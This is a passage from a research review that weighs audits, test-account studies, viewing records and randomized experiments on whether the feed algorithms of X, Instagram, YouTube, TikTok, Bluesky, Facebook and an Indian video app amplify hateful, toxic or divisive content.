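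| What the researchers compared with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain both the mismatch and the party difference. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and because X gives replies a high weight, the algorithm then shows them more similar posts. The researchers say this still needs a causal test. The evidence from replies is limited, since the team recorded only 961 usable reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies.

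A simpler possible explanation is that the algorithm favoured the same posts for everyone. It amplified posts expressing rule conformity, security and tradition, and demoted those expressing caring and dependability. Most people rate caring above tradition, and Republicans generally value tradition more than Democrats do, so favouring the same posts for everyone could produce both the overall mismatch and the gap between the parties. The study also found that the posts with the most engagement on X fitted Republicans' values better, which may explain why the algorithm would favour them.

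Popular accounts of the study go beyond its results. Stanford HAI describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the table shows the opposite for likes and reposts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) uses "ragebait" for the posts that X promotes to Democrats, but posts that clash with a reader's values need not be hostile. The study adds to the evidence that ranking departs from what users say they want, but it isn't evidence about hateful, toxic or divisive posts.

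### Limits of the design

All three studies of paired feeds or followed accounts relied on people who agreed to install desktop browser software, so none covered what people saw on their phones. In the 2023 American audit, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 77% leaned left. People who seek out hateful accounts may be especially reluctant to let researchers record their feeds. If a small group of users receives most of the hate speech, these samples could easily miss the people for whom ranking matters most.

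Milli and colleagues also looked at only the first ten tweets in each feed, whereas users in the French project viewed about 30 in a session. The researchers found no significant difference between higher and lower positions within the first ten, but ranking could have a different effect further down.

The comparison is also becoming harder to make because ranked feeds include more recommended posts from strangers, while chronological feeds contain only posts from followed accounts. Strangers' posts grew from 37% of the For You feed in 2023 to about half by late 2024, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024). *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) put their share at 80%. The last two figures come from test accounts, which may get more strangers' posts than ordinary users do.

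Milli and colleagues included posts from strangers in the ranked feed, so their figures combine the effect of reordering posts with the effect of adding strangers' posts. Bouchaud and colleagues excluded strangers' posts from their estimate of amplification, as did Epstein and colleagues. If most of a feed now comes from strangers, those two estimates leave out most of what the algorithm selects.

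The Following tab on X is no longer a reliable substitute for a chronological feed. The German audit reports that X ranked posts in both the For You and Following feeds, though it gave priority to recent posts in Following. If ranking favours hostile posts in both feeds, comparing them would understate how much ranking amplifies those posts. Earlier recommendations could also lead to an underestimate, because they have already influenced which accounts people follow.

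None of the audits measured hate speech directly, and the feeds collected so far might be too small for it. The American audit collected 1,730 feeds of each kind, or about 17,300 tweets of each kind. At the 2026 moderation audit's average rate of 0.29%, the chronological tweets would include about 50 hateful ones, and the ranked tweets would include about 68 if ranking amplified hate speech by a factor of 1.36. Chance could produce a gap of 18. To detect amplification of that size reliably, researchers would need roughly 50,000 tweets from each kind of feed. People would have to read them all because classifiers make too many mistakes, but this is less reading than the moderation audit required.

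### Whether the HateDay inference can rest on these audits

Milli and colleagues' finding on divisive tweets supports Tonneau and colleagues' inference in HateDay best when the hate is political. The American audit would have counted "Greens are vermin" as hostile, but probably not "Venezuelans are useless".

Ranking raised the share of tweets with animosity towards the other side from 8.5% to 11.6%, but this shows little about how it affects even political hate, because hateful tweets are a small part of the divisive ones. Suppose that 0.7% of tweets in a chronological feed were hateful and that all of these were among the 8.5%. The total would reach 11.6% if ranking tripled the hateful tweets to 2.1% and raised the rest from 7.8% to 9.5%, or if it removed every hateful tweet and raised the rest to 11.6%.

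Bandy and Lazovich's result is arguably more relevant than the American audit's, although the HateDay inference doesn't depend on it. Insults and targeted cursing are closer to hate speech than general political animosity is. Their data also come from ten months before the day HateDay sampled, when Twitter had the same owners as on that day. The American audit took place almost five months after it, under Musk. On this evidence, a ranked feed in 2022 could well have had a slightly smaller share of hate speech than a chronological one.

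If ranking amplified hate speech as much as it amplified divisive tweets, the effect would be noticeable but limited. A user who reads 200 tweets a day would see about 1.9 that are hateful by HateDay's definition, instead of 1.4. At the moderation audit's lower rate, and if exposure were evenly distributed, the share of these users who see at least seven hateful tweets a week would rise from 12% to about 32%.

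HateDay refers only to a "potential role" for algorithms. The audits are consistent with that, but they don't justify treating the gap between post samples and surveys as a sign of amplification. The 2026 moderation audit's claim that exposure to hate is "likely higher" in ranked feeds is more plausible for the number of hateful posts people see than for the share of posts that are hateful, since Twitter's users viewed more tweets, and more abusive ones in total, when the feed was ranked.

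## Test accounts and records of what people watch

People who seek out hateful accounts, or drift towards them, may never volunteer for an audit. Researchers can imitate them by opening a test account, behaving on it as a certain kind of user might, and recording what the platform recommends. The researchers know everything the account has searched for, watched and liked, but not how many real people behave that way. Records of what real people watch can show this, and the findings are usually much less alarming.

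### What the test accounts found

The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) reports a test by a group that studies antisemitism. Dupré (2026) repeated the test for the news site Futurism in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms*. JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says* reports that earlier in 2026 the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, tested whether antisemitic videos reach people who engage only with self-improvement content. *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024), a study for Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre, used accounts posing as boys and young men to test TikTok and YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos.

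| Test | Accounts | What the accounts did | What the platform recommended | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Project | several, with figures for one | searched for "synagogue" and watched suggested videos | 14 of 15 videos antisemitic within an hour | the group itself |
| Dupré | one | searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism", and opened some hateful posts | antisemitic posts within 20 minutes, and a feed full of them within an hour | the reporter |
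| Combat Antisemitism Movement | two | engaged with self-improvement content in 45-minute sessions over three days | about 19 of 59 videos antisemitic on one account | the group itself |
| Baker and colleagues | eight, plus two controls | ran seven searches and liked every problematic video | mostly "toxic" videos after 50–200 videos on Shorts and 200–350 on TikTok | the three researchers |

The Instagram tests come closest to measuring hate speech, although some of the videos were conspiracy theories that other annotators might have labelled differently. The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says* gives the count for the Nexus account and reports that nine of the videos were from verified accounts.

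On the new Nexus account, the top Instagram search result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated video of a rabbi welcoming the Antichrist, with over a million views. The testers' behavior had little to do with this result. The account had no history for Instagram to use, so the ranking of search results must have put the video there. In *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, Dupré (2026) reports finding a similar video among the first results on another decoy account.

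The feeds depended much more on what the testers did. The Nexus Project's summary says its researcher watched "a few" of the suggested videos, but the full guide, as Dupré quotes it, describes "watching a series of antisemitic Reels" for most of an hour. Dupré's own test involved no likes or follows, but it did involve opening hateful posts and scrolling through the profiles that shared them. Neither test shows that a search for "synagogue" is enough to fill a feed with antisemitism.

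Meta told Futurism that the Nexus report contained "factual inaccuracies", which its statement didn't specify, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not changed since 2025. But when the Nexus researchers reported videos, Instagram replied that the videos didn't break its rules, so Meta's prevalence figure may leave out some of the disputed videos.

In response to Dupré's test, Meta said that opening an account to engage with such content was "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This is too sweeping, because plenty of people search for "synagogue", and some will open a hateful post because it shocks them. Meta would have had a better case if it had pointed to the test account's lack of viewing history. If an algorithm went only by the share of antisemitic videos in a user's history, five such videos would make up half the history of an account that had watched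 ten, but 0.1% of the history of one that had watched 5,000. Real systems may give recent behaviour more weight, which would narrow the gap. But in the 2022 browser extension experiment, six weeks without reacting to toxic posts didn't change how many the algorithms selected for established users, so recommendations probably do change more slowly for older accounts.

The Combat Antisemitism Movement's test is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its accounts didn't seek out anything about Jews. *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* (Benson, 2026) reports that some antisemitic videos appeared in the first session. But the result comes from only two accounts, and a campaign group judged the videos.

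### How the Dublin accounts were steered

Baker and colleagues described their procedure in much more detail. Each account went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos. Between rounds, a researcher searched for a term, then watched and liked the top five results. On four of the eight active accounts, researchers searched for ordinary interests such as football, gaming and gym tips. On the other four, they searched for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist groups and influencers, using terms such as "Red Pill" and the name of the influencer Andrew Tate. On all eight accounts, they watched and liked any recommended video that was anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ, or that came from the manosphere. They watched only a few seconds of each of the others.

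The researchers labelled videos as toxic by theme, not by how rude they were. The label covered "alpha masculinity", misogyny and anti-feminism, reactionary right-wing commentary, and conspiracy theories, so a motivational clip about male dominance could qualify. The misogyny category is the closest to hate speech because it covers videos that attack or degrade women, but it also includes milder stereotypes. Videos in this category made up 8% of recommendations on TikTok and 24% on Shorts.

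In the first round, before any searches, 14 of the 400 videos were toxic by this definition, and ten of those went to one account. In the last round, 292 of 400 (73%) were toxic. (The summary's figures of 76% for TikTok and 78% for Shorts are each for one account, and the platform averages are 72% and 74.5%.) This rise is better evidence of what the algorithm does than the time it took for toxic videos to appear. All the accounts received their first one within 23 minutes, which isn't surprising if such videos are a few per cent of what a new account gets.

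The accounts' likes seem to have mattered more than their searches, at least on TikTok, where 37% of recommendations to accounts with ordinary interests were toxic, compared with 33% for those that searched for manosphere content. Searches made more difference on Shorts, where the figures were 52% for accounts with ordinary interests and 71% for those that searched for manosphere content. One TikTok account, posing as a 16-year-old boy with ordinary interests, received about 187 toxic videos out of 400. By design, it liked nearly all of them and almost nothing else apart from its search results. A real boy interested in football would be unlikely to like every manosphere video and skip every football clip.

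The round-by-round figures cover only the eight active accounts, so they don't distinguish what the platforms promote unprompted from what they supply to users who engage with it. Figures for the two control accounts, which didn't engage with anything in particular, could show what a passive user gets.

### What American YouTube users watched

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist*, recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube between July and December 2020. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants, who kept a browser extension installed for a median of 133 days. The extension recorded the videos they watched and those YouTube recommended beside the one playing. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people with high racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to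 resemble the US adult population.

The researchers used lists by scholars, journalists and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels, including the white supremacist David Duke's. They also identified 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The most prominent was Joe Rogan's. The study measured exposure to channels rather than to hate speech, so it counted an extremist channel's harmless videos but not a hateful comment under a cooking video.

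| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of all video views | 2.96% | 0.51% |
| Participants who account for 80% of the viewing time | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Views by people who subscribed to at least one channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Views that followed a visit to another website | 52.4% | 46.6% |

Outside links also led to about 41% of views of ordinary channels, so they are less distinctive than the paper's title suggests. Subscriptions and prior attitudes are stronger evidence that viewers wanted these videos. Many participants had answered questions about women and race in 2018. Chen and colleagues estimated that people with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and those with the highest score for 383 minutes. The second estimate is very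 rough, ranging from 76 minutes to 32 hours, but even 76 minutes is far above 0.4.

Recommendations to these channels were very rare beside news and other ordinary videos, but beside videos from extremist channels, 41% of recommendations were to extremist channels' videos. To see how often YouTube introduced people to more extreme content, the researchers counted cases in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. Only 3% of participants ever did so, and 1% reached an extremist channel this way.

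Only 6.1% of participants watched an extremist channel at all, so the 1% who reached one through such a recommendation at least once were about one in six of those viewers. These visits made up only about 0.4% of views of extremist channels. Recommendations may therefore have introduced a noticeable part of the audience to this material while accounting directly for very little of the viewing. The one-in-six estimate is uncertain because 1% of the sample is about 12 people.

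Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. It covers only desktop browsers and the recommendations beside videos, not phones or YouTube's homepage. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content. Some of the subscribers may have found their channels through the old algorithm, and that algorithm might also have contributed to the resentment they reported in 2018.

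### Bots that start from a real user's history

Viewing records alone can't show what people would have watched if they had accepted YouTube's suggestions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Four bots first watched the same sequence of videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then continued with what the person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule: play the top recommendation, pick a random video from the sidebar, or pick a random video from the homepage.

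Budak and colleagues report that the bots following recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did. If the algorithm pulled people towards partisan videos against their inclinations, these bots should have watched more of them than the bot that copied the person. On average, then, users' own choices led them to more partisan content than the recommendations would have.

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies could come from how their accounts chose videos. The rule-following bots chose by position, regardless of content, whereas the Dublin accounts picked out the problematic videos and liked them all. The Dublin results therefore show what YouTube recommends to someone who keeps choosing the same kind of video, while the bot results show what it recommends to someone who doesn't choose videos for their content.

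The comparison doesn't remove the algorithm's earlier influence, because recommendations had helped shape the history that all four bots started from. It also measured partisan content, which isn't necessarily hateful, toxic or even divisive.

### The argument that exposure is low and concentrated

Budak and colleagues draw on both kinds of YouTube study to argue that public debate exaggerates exposure to false and inflammatory content. One of their points is that large counts are cited without the totals needed to judge them. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. A few people saw most of this content, so the typical user saw even less than such averages imply. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts.

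The heaviest viewers of extremist channels already tended to hold resentful attitudes, and many subscribed or followed links from fringe websites. When Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in 2021, its users consumed fringe content on similar sites instead. Budak and colleagues conclude that demand matters more than algorithms, which on average steer people towards moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to those who have sought it out.

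Concentrated viewing is weak evidence of motivation by itself, because viewing of almost anything is uneven. In Chen and colleagues' data, 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of views of mainstream news channels. The 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing were about seven people in a sample of 1,181, and the margin of error runs from zero to 4.6%. The case for motivation therefore rests on the subscriptions and the 2018 survey answers.

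The argument also may not extend far to hate speech. Most of the evidence concerns untrustworthy websites, propaganda accounts and extremist channels, which people usually have to click on or follow, but hateful replies can appear under any post. Only 6.1% of Chen and colleagues' participants watched an extremist channel over several months, so most of the two thirds of internet users who say they often encounter hate speech must be referring to something else. Some heavily exposed people also aren't looking for hate and don't belong to a motivated fringe. In Britain, lesbian, gay and bisexual adults were about twice as likely as heterosexual adults to tell Ofcom that they had seen hateful content in the past four weeks.

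Budak and colleagues largely agree with critics who say that averages hide the people who see the most. They want platforms to publish measures of exposure among the heaviest viewers, where they think the risk of harm is greatest.

The objection about countries is more serious because nearly all of their evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and they expect exposure to be higher elsewhere. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent combating false or misleading content went to countries outside the US. As of 2021, it was available in 110 languages but had human reviewers for only 70.

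The few figures from elsewhere partly support this. HateDay found its highest rate of hateful tweets in India but its lowest in Kenya. In Kalra's study of an Indian video app, even the users who had previously seen the smallest amount of toxic content viewed about ten toxic posts a month. Exposure there was not limited to a small group of users, although toxic content is much more common than hate speech and would be more evenly spread among users in any country.

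### How both kinds of evidence can be right

Researchers can use test accounts to measure how strongly a platform responds to someone who lingers on hateful content, and viewing records to estimate how many people do. In the YouTube data, 41% of the recommendations beside an extremist channel's video were for extremist channels, compared with 0.4% of recommendations overall, yet these channels received only about one view in 200.

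Meta's published rate puts a rough limit on how many people could have a feed like the Nexus account's. If 14 in 15 videos in such a feed are hateful, and 0.02% of all views are of hateful content, these feeds can account for at most one view in about 4,700. If everyone watches the same amount, that is up to 214,000 people for every billion users. Because other users see hateful posts too, the real number would have to be lower, unless Meta's reviewers miss many of the videos that the Nexus Project counted. A tiny worldwide rate is therefore compatible with some feeds being filled with antisemitism, which would still be a serious problem for a large number of people.

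Changes in the platforms may also explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues recorded desktop viewing in 2020, before YouTube launched Shorts in the United States, while the Instagram tests took place after Meta had relaxed its speech rules in 2025. Baker and colleagues cite earlier tests by the charity Reset Australia in which Shorts adapted to a viewer's behaviour more aggressively than ordinary YouTube and showed more extreme videos sooner. If short-video feeds on phones also respond this fast to real users, the 2020 records probably understate how many people now reach hateful content through recommendations.

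## Experiments that change how the feed is ranked

Experiments can show how a feed's ranking affects the number of posts people read and whom they choose to follow. Researchers randomly assign users to different rankings for weeks. The groups therefore start with similar tastes on average, and any later difference that is too large to be chance comes from the ranking. An audit can't measure these effects because it compares two feeds that the same person could see at one moment, while that person goes on using the platform as before.

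Without random assignment, users' own choice of feed would distort a comparison between feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues surveyed active American X users before a seven-week experiment (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) and found that 24% already used the chronological feed. These people used X more often than the others, and were more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to read hard news on X (73% against 68%). If their feeds were calmer, the cause might be these differences rather than the algorithm.

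Four large experiments changed how the whole feed was ranked, whereas the extension tested by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues only hid toxic posts. Two of the four experiments measured toxic content, one measured uncivil content and slurs, and one measured only the politics of posts and the kinds of account they came from.

### Random posts on an Indian video app

Kalra worked with TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian app with about 200 million monthly users. Users mostly scroll through a personalised feed and rarely follow one another. In February 2023 the company began showing 2 million randomly chosen users posts picked without regard to their tastes, and kept 6 million others on the normal algorithm. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so the sample isn't limited to people willing to let researchers watch them.

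Kalra's published results cover only 231,814 of the 8 million users, the Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. Of these, 63,041 received random posts. The figures in the table are all first-month averages for this sample, so they can be combined.

| Per user, in one month | Personalised feed | Random posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
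| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts as a share of all views | 7.6% | 6.5% | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

The number of toxic posts people see is the number of posts they view multiplied by the toxic share. The 27% fall therefore splits into two parts:

0.856 (posts viewed) × 0.856 (toxic share) = 0.733

Users with personalised feeds saw 1.36 times as many toxic posts as users with random feeds. Half of the difference arose because users with random feeds viewed fewer posts, and half because a smaller share of those posts was toxic. An audit would have measured only the difference in share, giving an amplification of 1.17.

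If every user counts equally instead of every view, the toxic share fell less, from 7.4% to 6.8% for the average user, which gives an amplification of 1.09. The result also depends on the cut-off for calling a post toxic. Kalra reports a fall of 27% with a cut-off of 0.2 out of 1 on Perspective, the toxicity classifier, but 14% with the raw scores.

Time on the app fell by 35%, or about five minutes a day. The number of posts viewed fell much less, so people probably moved on from random posts faster.

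The software still matched the random posts to a set of preferences, but it drew each treated user's preferences at random from around the control group's average, so the posts were not quite a random sample of what people upload. If the algorithm favours toxic posts for everyone, the random feeds would have kept that bias. The experiment therefore measures the effect of tailoring a feed to each person, and could understate how much the algorithm amplifies toxic posts relative to their share of all posts on the app.

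Personalisation raised exposure to toxic posts for some users and lowered it for others. Kalra sorted users into fifths by how toxic their feeds had been in December. In the most exposed fifth, people given random posts saw 49% fewer toxic posts than the control group, which saw 38, and viewed 23% fewer posts overall. The toxic share of what they viewed must have fallen by about a third, so personalisation had amplified toxic posts by a factor of about 1.5 for them. In the least exposed fifth, people given random posts saw about 13 toxic posts instead of 10 and viewed as many posts as before. The factor for them was about 0.77, so the normal algorithm had been showing them fewer toxic posts than random selection did.

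In the French audit of Twitter, however, amplification was unrelated to how toxic the accounts people followed were. The two results are compatible because the French comparison feeds contained only posts from accounts the person followed, so they already reflected that person's taste for hostile content. On TipTop the comparison feed was roughly the same for everyone, so differences in taste show up as differences in amplification.

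### What users did with fewer toxic posts

People given random posts shared 35% fewer posts overall but only 20% fewer toxic ones. The average ratio of toxic posts a user shared to toxic posts they viewed rose from 4.0% to 4.7%. Kalra takes this as evidence that people have fairly fixed tastes and seek out what the feed no longer supplies. Those given random posts searched more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views, so most of the effect must come from people being more willing to share the toxic posts they still saw.

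To estimate how much the feed influences sharing, Kalra built a model in which

s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

Here s is the toxic share of the posts a user passes on, q is the toxic share of the feed, p is the user's own taste for toxic posts, and θ (theta) is the influence of the feed, from 0 to 1. The estimate of θ is 0.16, so halving the toxic share of someone's feed would reduce the toxic share of what they pass on by only about 10%. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that, before the experiment, each feed's toxic share had already settled at exactly p.

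TipTop's users mostly share posts to WhatsApp, where friends and relatives see them outside any ranked feed, so what users share affects what others see. Exposure to toxic content may also have fallen less overall than it did on TipTop. In a follow-up survey, people who had previously seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other video apps if they had received random posts, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06).

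Kalra's abstract refers to hateful content aimed at minorities, but the main results cover toxic posts of all kinds. A separate analysis comes closer to hate speech by looking at posts that were both toxic and political, most of which attacked Muslims. Sharing again fell most among the users who had seen the most toxic content. This analysis measures what users shared, not what they saw, and a classifier rather than annotators identified the posts.

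### Three rankings on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders create feeds for its users. William Brady, who also led the studies of overestimated outrage, used this feature in 2024 to build three rankings with colleagues. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of them for eight weeks around the presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

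One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Facebook do, and another showed the newest posts first. The team designed the third, called "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. Northwestern University reports nearly 80% more of both after the election, but that figure seems to apply only to outrage. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts.

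According to a reading note on the team's Nature paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, engagement ranking increased toxic content by only 13–17%, compared with 79.2% for outrage after the election. About 6% of all Bluesky posts were toxic. If toxic posts made up the same share of the chronological feeds, engagement ranking raised that share to about 7%.

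This is the most direct evidence that the amplification of one kind of hostile content does not reliably predict the amplification of another. With the same people, platform and algorithm, outrage increased several times as much as toxicity. If ranking affects hate speech more as it affects toxic content, audits of anger or divisive posts may overstate how much it amplifies hate speech. That condition may not hold, because hateful posts can also express a great deal of outrage.

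One likely reason for the gap is that few people react to toxic posts. According to the reading note, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with one, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. A model that predicts each reader's reactions would therefore score toxic posts low for most readers, whereas posts expressing outrage over an election can draw likes from people who would not like an insulting post.

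After the election, participants with the engagement feed also gave higher estimates of how much people in their network disliked the other party. Their estimates were about 4.5 points higher on the survey's scale than those of participants with the chronological feed. This matters for surveys of hate speech because a feed can make a platform seem nastier by adding outrage, even when it adds few toxic posts.

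Participants who saw more toxic posts underestimated how tolerant their network was of toxic language. The researchers had expected them to think that others approved of such posts. Kellogg Insight and the reading note both report this result, but Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the reverse. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

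The team's own feed contained less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement feed, and after the election people enjoyed Bluesky more with it. Kellogg Insight reports that the feed's algorithm only reduced the reach of the most prolific accounts, without judging content, while Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If Northwestern is right, toxic posts fell partly because the algorithm was designed to show fewer of them, so the result doesn't show that limiting prolific users would be enough to cause the drop.

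Bluesky's users lean left, and the election produced an unusual amount of outrage. The team also built the engagement feed to imitate a commercial algorithm, apparently without the large platforms' filters against hateful posts. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect of ranking by engagement alone than of what happens on Facebook or X.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

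The largest platforms rarely let academics alter their ranking, but Meta did during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December. The group spent substantially less time on the platforms than users who kept the normal ranking.

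On Facebook, people with chronological feeds saw less content classified as uncivil and less content containing slurs, so Facebook's algorithm had been amplifying both. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the same algorithm had been reducing these. The abstract doesn't give the size of these changes.

A related experiment with Meta gives an idea of how common such content was. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from sources that shared their politics.

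| Share of what users saw on Facebook | Normal feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Content containing slurs | 0.034% | 0.030% |

Both shares fell by a little over a tenth. Some of the hostility in people's feeds evidently came from their own political side, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that users mind attacks on their own side more than attacks on the other side.

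In the experiments at Meta, the closest category to hate speech was content with slurs, which was very rare. But Nyhan and colleagues' daily figures imply that participants saw roughly 300 to 370 items a day, so a little over half of them would have seen a slur in any given week if exposure was spread evenly.

Counting slurs is still a poor way to measure hate speech. In the quarter just before the election, Facebook's worldwide rate for hate speech was about three times the share of content with slurs among these American users, so most hateful posts probably contained no slur on the researchers' list.

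### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* because its control group had not had Facebook's ordinary algorithm throughout. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the news feed, which it called "break-glass" measures, to reduce the visibility of unreliable news. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

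Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feeds than of the chronological ones. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020 and stayed lower until March 2021. They argued that the emergency measures may have caused a considerable part of the gap between the feeds.

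The measures are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the ranked and chronological feeds. They overlapped with about 56% of the experiment. If they cut the share of content from untrustworthy sources in ranked feeds by 24% during that time and had no effect on chronological feeds, then without them the normal algorithm would still have shown a share about 32% smaller than the chronological feed did. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and Bagchi and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the measures from that of other events after the election.

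According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers stood by their conclusions but agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms used at other times. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have changed the results. Meta told the editor of Science, which published both papers, that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

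The dispute is about untrustworthy news, and neither side measured how the emergency measures affected incivility or slurs. If they had any effect on hostile content, they most likely reduced it, since unreliable political sites also publish a lot of angry material. Facebook's ranked feed would then have contained less hostile content than usual during the experiment. It still contained more uncivil content and slurs than the chronological feed, so the experiment's estimate of how much ranking amplifies hostile content is, if anything, too low.

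### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X let users choose between the For You and Following feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 85% said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed.

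Some participants also installed an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. It collected 268,532 posts from each kind of feed.

| Posts in the feed | Following (chronological) | For You (ranked) |
|---|---|---|
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
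| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Median number of likes | 40 | 933 |

The study doesn't report how toxic, divisive or hateful the posts were. Activists probably post more hostile content than news organisations do, so replacing news posts with activists' posts may have increased the anger in the ranked feeds, as in the American audit earlier that year. But activists also post petitions and announcements, and entertainment accounts gained more than activists did.

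Half of the posts in the ranked feeds had at least 933 likes, whereas most hateful tweets in the 2026 moderation audit drew no early reaction. This suggests that ranking keeps most hateful posts out of most feeds, as it does with most posts of any kind.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their use of X and made their political opinions more conservative. For example, they were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

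Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. At the end of the study, 11.7% of the people who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, many of which the algorithm may have suggested in earlier years, and continued to see their posts.

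Switching the algorithm on also changed the chronological feed. After the seven weeks, the researchers checked each person's Following feed, whether or not the person was using it. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, a rise of 9 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (2.6 to 15.5 points) because few of the people who started on the chronological feed also ran the extension at the end.

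This experiment is evidence that audits can understate amplification, because an audit of these participants after the seven weeks would have counted the 60% increase as their own choice. The fall in uncivil content in the 2020 Facebook experiment probably also understates what the algorithm had added over the years, because participants had long used ranked feeds before they moved to chronological ones.

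Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts by politics and type, not hostility, so whether the ranked feed also leads people to follow hateful accounts is unknown. People who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently to new content than other users. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics left the results much the same, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

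### How the estimates compare

The table gives the amplification in each experiment.

| Experiment | Platform | Comparison feed | Content measured | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra | TipTop, 2023 | random posts | toxic | 1.17 |
| The same, most exposed fifth | TipTop, 2023 | random posts | toxic | about 1.5 |
| The same, least exposed fifth | TipTop, 2023 | random posts | toxic | about 0.77 |
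| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky, 2024 | chronological | toxic | 1.13–1.17 |
| The same | Bluesky, 2024 | chronological | moral outrage | about 1.37 before the election, 1.79 after |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | chronological | uncivil; slurs | above 1 for both |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | chronological | posts by political activists | 1.27 |

The two estimates for toxic content are close, although they come from very different apps, countries and comparison feeds. The agreement may be partly luck, since a different way of averaging would give 1.09 for TipTop, and the French audit of Twitter found 1.5 for toxic tweets from followed accounts. A typical amplification of about 1.1 to 1.5 for toxic content fits all three.

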